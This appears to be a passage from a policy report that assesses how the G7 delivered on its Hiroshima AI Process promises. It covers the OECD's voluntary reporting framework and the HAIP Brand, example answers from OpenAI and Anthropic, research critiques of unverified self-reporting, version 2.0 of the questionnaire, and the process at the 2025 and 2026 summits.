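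Rapson's complaint about money applies fully to the Apulia text. The leaders named no sum for AI, though elsewhere in the communiqué they named about $50 billion for Ukraine, at least $20 billion over three years for investment in women's empowerment and up to $150 million for green infrastructure in Africa. The omission matters less for the questionnaire, which is cheap to run, than for the hub or safety research.

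In May, the group had also set its own goals for the summit. *2024 Apulia Summit Goals Set* (Hazra and Bisagni, 2024) lists five on the digital economy: the Hiroshima framework, the code, AI in the public sector, cross-border data flows and AI for development. The leaders addressed all five subjects, but this was not a hard test because the group had deliberately written the goals in the style of G7 documents. A more demanding labour goal was for policies on AI in the workplace to be consistent with the Hiroshima code and principles. The leaders did not link workplace policies to either, and did not mention the Hiroshima process in the paragraph on the action plan.

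A year later the group checked whether members had kept a sample of 20 Apulia commitments. The one on AI was that AI should foster "inclusiveness and equal opportunities in the world of work". *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) gave members an average of 94% on it, with full marks for everyone except France. A member needed four "strong actions" for full marks, and the examples ranged from retraining programmes to putting AI into school curriculums. A rich country might have taken many of these actions without any summit. None of the 20 commitments concerned the Code of Conduct, so the high score is not evidence about the pilot or the brand.

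## How the promises on the Code of Conduct were carried out

The G7 delivered both the reporting framework and the brand. The framework opened in February 2025, five weeks after Italy's G7 presidency ended. By the end of November 2026, the OECD had published 60 reports from 44 organisations, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The OECD checks the reports for completeness but not accuracy. The public therefore has many developers' own accounts of how they follow the code, but little independent evidence of whether they do.

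### From pilot to launch

The OECD piloted a draft questionnaire from 19 July to 6 September 2024, according to its *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024), though the G7 Italian Presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) gives the start date as 9 July. Twenty organisations from ten countries took part, including large technology companies, start-ups, universities and consultancies that work on AI compliance and auditing. None came from France or from Italy, which held the G7 presidency at the time.

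The G7 members decided not to publish the pilot answers, so that participants could be frank. The OECD did publish a count of what they wanted changed:

- 14 wanted the OECD to merge repetitive questions.
- 13 wanted more flexible formatting, such as bullet points and links.
- 12 wanted clearer instructions, with word limits and examples.
- 9 wanted explanations of vague terms, including "unreasonable risks" and "significant incidents".
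- 6 wanted a closer match with other voluntary schemes.
- 6 wanted to know how the OECD would use and share their answers, and four of these worried about disclosing sensitive information.

Most of these requests would make the form easier to fill in. None is for outside checks on the answers, although some participants audit AI professionally.

The G7's digital ministers discussed the results at Cernobbio on 15 October 2024, two weeks after Kishida left office. They said they aimed to "advance" the framework by the end of the year. The G7 Italian Presidency listed the remaining work as comparing the questionnaire with existing ones, shortening it, building an online form and proposing a brand. The OECD opened the framework on 7 February 2025, according to *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, and set 15 April as the first deadline.

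### What an organisation has to do

An organisation that develops or deploys advanced AI may report if it is based in an OECD country, a GPAI member country or a country that adheres to the OECD's AI Recommendation. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) points out that this excludes organisations from 13 countries in the Friends Group, including Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates. Those countries' governments support the code, but their companies cannot use the G7's own method of showing that they follow it.

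The first version of the questionnaire had 39 questions. The OECD matched each section to the code's numbered actions, as the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* shows:

| Section | Questions | Actions in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying and evaluating risks | 8 | 1, 4, 6, 10 |
| Managing risks and securing information | 8 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 |
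| Transparency about AI systems | 5 | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| Governance and handling of incidents | 8 | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| Labelling and tracing AI content | 2 | 7, 10 |
| Safety research and investment | 4 | 1, 7, 8 |
| Benefits to society | 4 | 9 |

Organisations must answer every question, attest that the answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge, and report again at least every 12 months. The OECD's staff then check that the organisation is in an eligible country, that it has answered all the questions and that its links work. They may ask for supporting material that stays private, but they do not assess the substance. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* sets out these rules. After these checks, the OECD publishes the report in full.

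The brand that the leaders promised in Apulia is now the HAIP Brand (from the initials of the Hiroshima AI Process). It is a listing on the OECD's website that shows each organisation's name, logo and report. To be listed, an organisation must commit to the code and complete the questionnaire. The OECD states that a listing does not endorse the organisation's practices or certify that it complies with the code. The brand therefore has the weaker of the meanings that the communiqué left open.

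The OECD may remove an organisation from its listing if it goes more than a year without reporting, ignores a request for more information or is based in an ineligible country. It may also remove one that gave inaccurate information or acted against its own report. That last rule is the closest the G7 has come to a penalty under the code. But the OECD does not examine the substance of reports, so a journalist, a rival or an employee would probably have to find the discrepancy first. The company would lose only its listing.

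### One action, two answers

Action 7 of the code is to help people recognise AI-generated content, for example through watermarks, where technically feasible. In question 5b, the OECD asks whether and how the organisation uses labels, watermarks or similar tools, and whether it follows international standards. Rapson considered content authentication and transparency reporting among the most concrete parts of the Hiroshima process, so a developer ought to be able to answer precisely.

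OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) states that the company attaches "content credentials" to images and videos from DALL·E 3, GPT-4o and Sora. These are cryptographically signed records of how and when a file was made or changed. OpenAI also puts a hidden watermark in audio from its Voice Engine and has developed visible watermarks for Sora's videos. It sits on the steering committee of C2PA, the coalition behind content credentials.

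A reader can test part of this answer by making an image and looking for the credentials, so it is more useful than a general promise to be responsible. But OpenAI gives no figures for how often the marks survive copying and editing, and it concedes that credentials depend on other companies adopting them. The answer covers pictures, video and sound but leaves out text, which is ChatGPT's main output. OpenAI may have thought that marking text was not yet feasible, which the code would allow for, but it does not make that argument.

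Other answers are less informative. When the OECD asks about joint projects on AI safety and on tools for evaluating risks, OpenAI refers the reader to question 5b, which is mostly about labelling content. This still passes the staff's check for completeness because the box is not empty.

Anthropic answered question 5b with one sentence referring the reader to the Transparency Hub, a section of its website. Most of Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) takes the same form. The company may well publish more on the Hub than would fit in the questionnaire, but it can revise those pages at any time. The report is therefore a poor record of what Anthropic claimed to be doing in April 2025, and a reader cannot easily compare it with the next one.

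### What researchers found in the first reports

The first reports, published in spring 2025, came from 19 organisations. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists Google, Microsoft and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea among them. Six more organisations reported by the end of the year.

The OECD based its study, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, on 20 of the reports. Its summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, describes some differences between organisations. For example, developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, and only larger firms were trying out watermarks and content credentials. Several participants also said that writing the report had improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams. This is plausible, although they said it to the body that runs the scheme.

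Bogen and colleagues, most of them from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, made a broader study. They read the 24 reports available by late November 2025, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed developers, civil society groups and people who had helped design the framework. They recruited survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the survey does not represent the AI field as a whole. Their findings are fairly critical, even though Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all filed reports, donate to Brookings, and one of the researchers had moved to Amazon Web Services by publication.

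The reports were hard to compare. They ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, ten mixed this with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. Most answers were also hard to verify. Organisations seldom separated what they already did from what they planned, and those that described safety tests rarely gave results such as error rates. Bogen and colleagues partly blamed the questionnaire, because many questions were worded as "Does your organization do X?" and a company could answer them truthfully without explaining anything.

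They also found that fewer than half of the seventeen organisations on the task force that helped develop the framework filed a report. These organisations knew the form well, so lack of awareness cannot explain why most of them did not file.

Researchers at the University of Tokyo, whose work Bogen and colleagues summarise, interviewed 11 reporting organisations and proposed a system for ranking or scoring the reports. According to the OECD, the participants objected that ranking could penalise honesty and discourage organisations from taking part. Their concern is reasonable, since a company that admits a gap could score below one that writes vaguely. But a competent scorer would mark vagueness down, and without scoring, a careful report is listed in the same way as an empty one.

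### Version 2.0 and the reports of 2026

The OECD launched a revised questionnaire in Paris on 28 May 2026, alongside a meeting of the G7's digital ministers under the French presidency. It wanted to attract smaller firms and reach "beyond large model developers" (OECD, 2026). Respondents now state whether they develop models, build applications on them or use them, and the OECD recommends questions for each role. Many questions have tick-boxes, with room for explanation. New questions cover agentic AI, meaning systems that take actions on their own.

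Some of the changes address the earlier complaints. In the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, organisations can tick separate boxes for internal and independent red-teaming. They must also describe who has the authority to deploy a model and what evidence that person needs, which is much harder to answer with just "yes". Nine participants in the 2024 pilot had wanted an explanation of terms such as "unreasonable risks", but in version 2.0 the OECD asks each organisation to explain where its own threshold lies. Readers will be able to compare the thresholds, but the G7 still has no common one.

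More than 50 organisations had pledged by the launch to complete the new form. The OECD (2026) published a list of them with 55 legible names. At the end of November, 20 of these organisations had a 2026 report on the OECD's public list of reports. Mistral AI, Capgemini, Amazon and SoftBank were among those that had not yet reported. The pledge had no fixed deadline, but the OECD had asked organisations to report by 1 September if they wanted to be included in its next analysis.

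Participation still grew, from 25 reports in 2025 to 35 in 2026 on the OECD's list. Of the 35, 19 came from organisations that had not reported before. Ten were French, after none the year before, so France's G7 presidency seems to have helped recruit participants. Italy's presidency had no such effect, as no Italian organisation appears on the list in either year. No British organisation appears either.

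Nine of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025, including Amazon, SoftBank and the Israeli developer AI21, had not reported again by the end of November 2026. All nine had passed the 12-month limit. Their old reports were still on the public list. The rules allow the OECD to delist the organisations from the brand but do not require it to.

### The case against unverified reports, and for them

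*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes the OECD framework as "voluntary, self-attested and unverified". A developer with something to hide can decline to take part, one that takes part can leave out embarrassing information, and the OECD will not challenge its account.

Data from Saeri and colleagues suggest that selective disclosure is a real risk. They checked annual reports and other public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies to see which of 24 AI risks each company acknowledged. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination and only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that a system pursues aims its makers did not intend. The results show what companies tend to write about when they choose the risks themselves, although the documents were not Hiroshima reports and the sample leaves out unlisted developers. Saeri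 and colleagues want companies to report on a standard set of risks, plus others suited to their sector and role.

Bogen and colleagues argue that the framework lets companies learn from one another, helps business customers choose a supplier, and gives researchers and eventually governments a picture of common practice, though its defenders do not claim that it proves any company safe. A public statement also gives critics something specific to hold a company to. For a small AI firm with no published safety policy, the report may be its first such statement.

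The defenders' other argument is that one report can be useful in countries with different laws. Habuka and Socol de la Osa offer some support for this, having compared AI regulation across the G7 and found a high degree of interoperability. A shared questionnaire makes sense for governments that agree on much of what developers should do but not on whether to compel them. But the saving for companies is limited. The OECD warns that taking part does not count as compliance with any other framework, so a developer still has to satisfy each regulator separately.

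Climate reporting, which Saeri and colleagues describe, is a hopeful precedent. Companies first reported their emissions voluntarily and inconsistently, then under a common framework, and finally under legal requirements. When Britain required listed companies to report emissions, they cut them by about 8% relative to European peers. Because that cut followed a legal duty to report, it is a good reason to use the Hiroshima framework as a draft for later rules, but only weak evidence that the voluntary version will change what developers do.

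Independent checks would help even without a law. Bogen and colleagues suggest that organisations state which parts of a report outsiders have audited, who audited them, when, and what they found. This modest addition would let careful developers distinguish themselves from those that only write good reports.

### The process at later summits

Canada hosted the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, where the G7 leaders issued a separate statement on AI and prosperity. They planned to use the results of the Hiroshima AI Process to build trust in AI among businesses and consumers, and they listed the Friends Group among the initiatives through which they would work with developing countries. Their only promise about the reporting framework was to raise awareness of it.

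In 2023 the G7 wrote the code for developers of the most advanced systems, with warnings about weapons and models that copy themselves. By 2025 the purpose had shifted, and most of the passages on the Hiroshima Process were about helping small firms adopt AI with confidence. The two aims are compatible, but a small firm buying an AI product has little use for a promise about frontier risks unless somebody has checked it.

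The leaders' statement also covers two Italian projects. The action plan on AI at work existed by then, and the leaders promised to carry it out, partly through a voluntary collection of best practices. They named the AI Hub for Sustainable Development as a channel for work with developing countries but reported no results from it.

France held the next summit at Evian in June 2026. At a working lunch on AI on 17 June, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that Japan had led international discussions on "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" through the Hiroshima process. She also spoke of the serious risks of frontier AI and Japan's wish to host an AI summit. The official overview by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Working Lunch on "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption"* (2026), records these remarks but no request about the code or the reports. The lunch would have been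 a good moment for such a request, because the chief executives of Anthropic, Mistral, OpenAI and several other AI companies were there.

Japan has put more visible effort into the Friends Group, which had grown to 57 countries and one region by January 2026, according to Bogen and colleagues. In March the group met in Tokyo and adopted an action plan for the year, as recorded in *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy.

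Kishida has remained active in diplomacy since leaving office, travelling to the Philippines in 2026 as Takaichi's special envoy. On 26 June, nine days after the Evian lunch, he was due to speak at the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan (FCCJ) in Tokyo. The FCCJ's notice, *Fumio Kishida, Former Prime Minister of Japan* (2026), gives his subject as Japan's diplomacy and its place in an uncertain world, and doesn't mention AI or the Hiroshima process.
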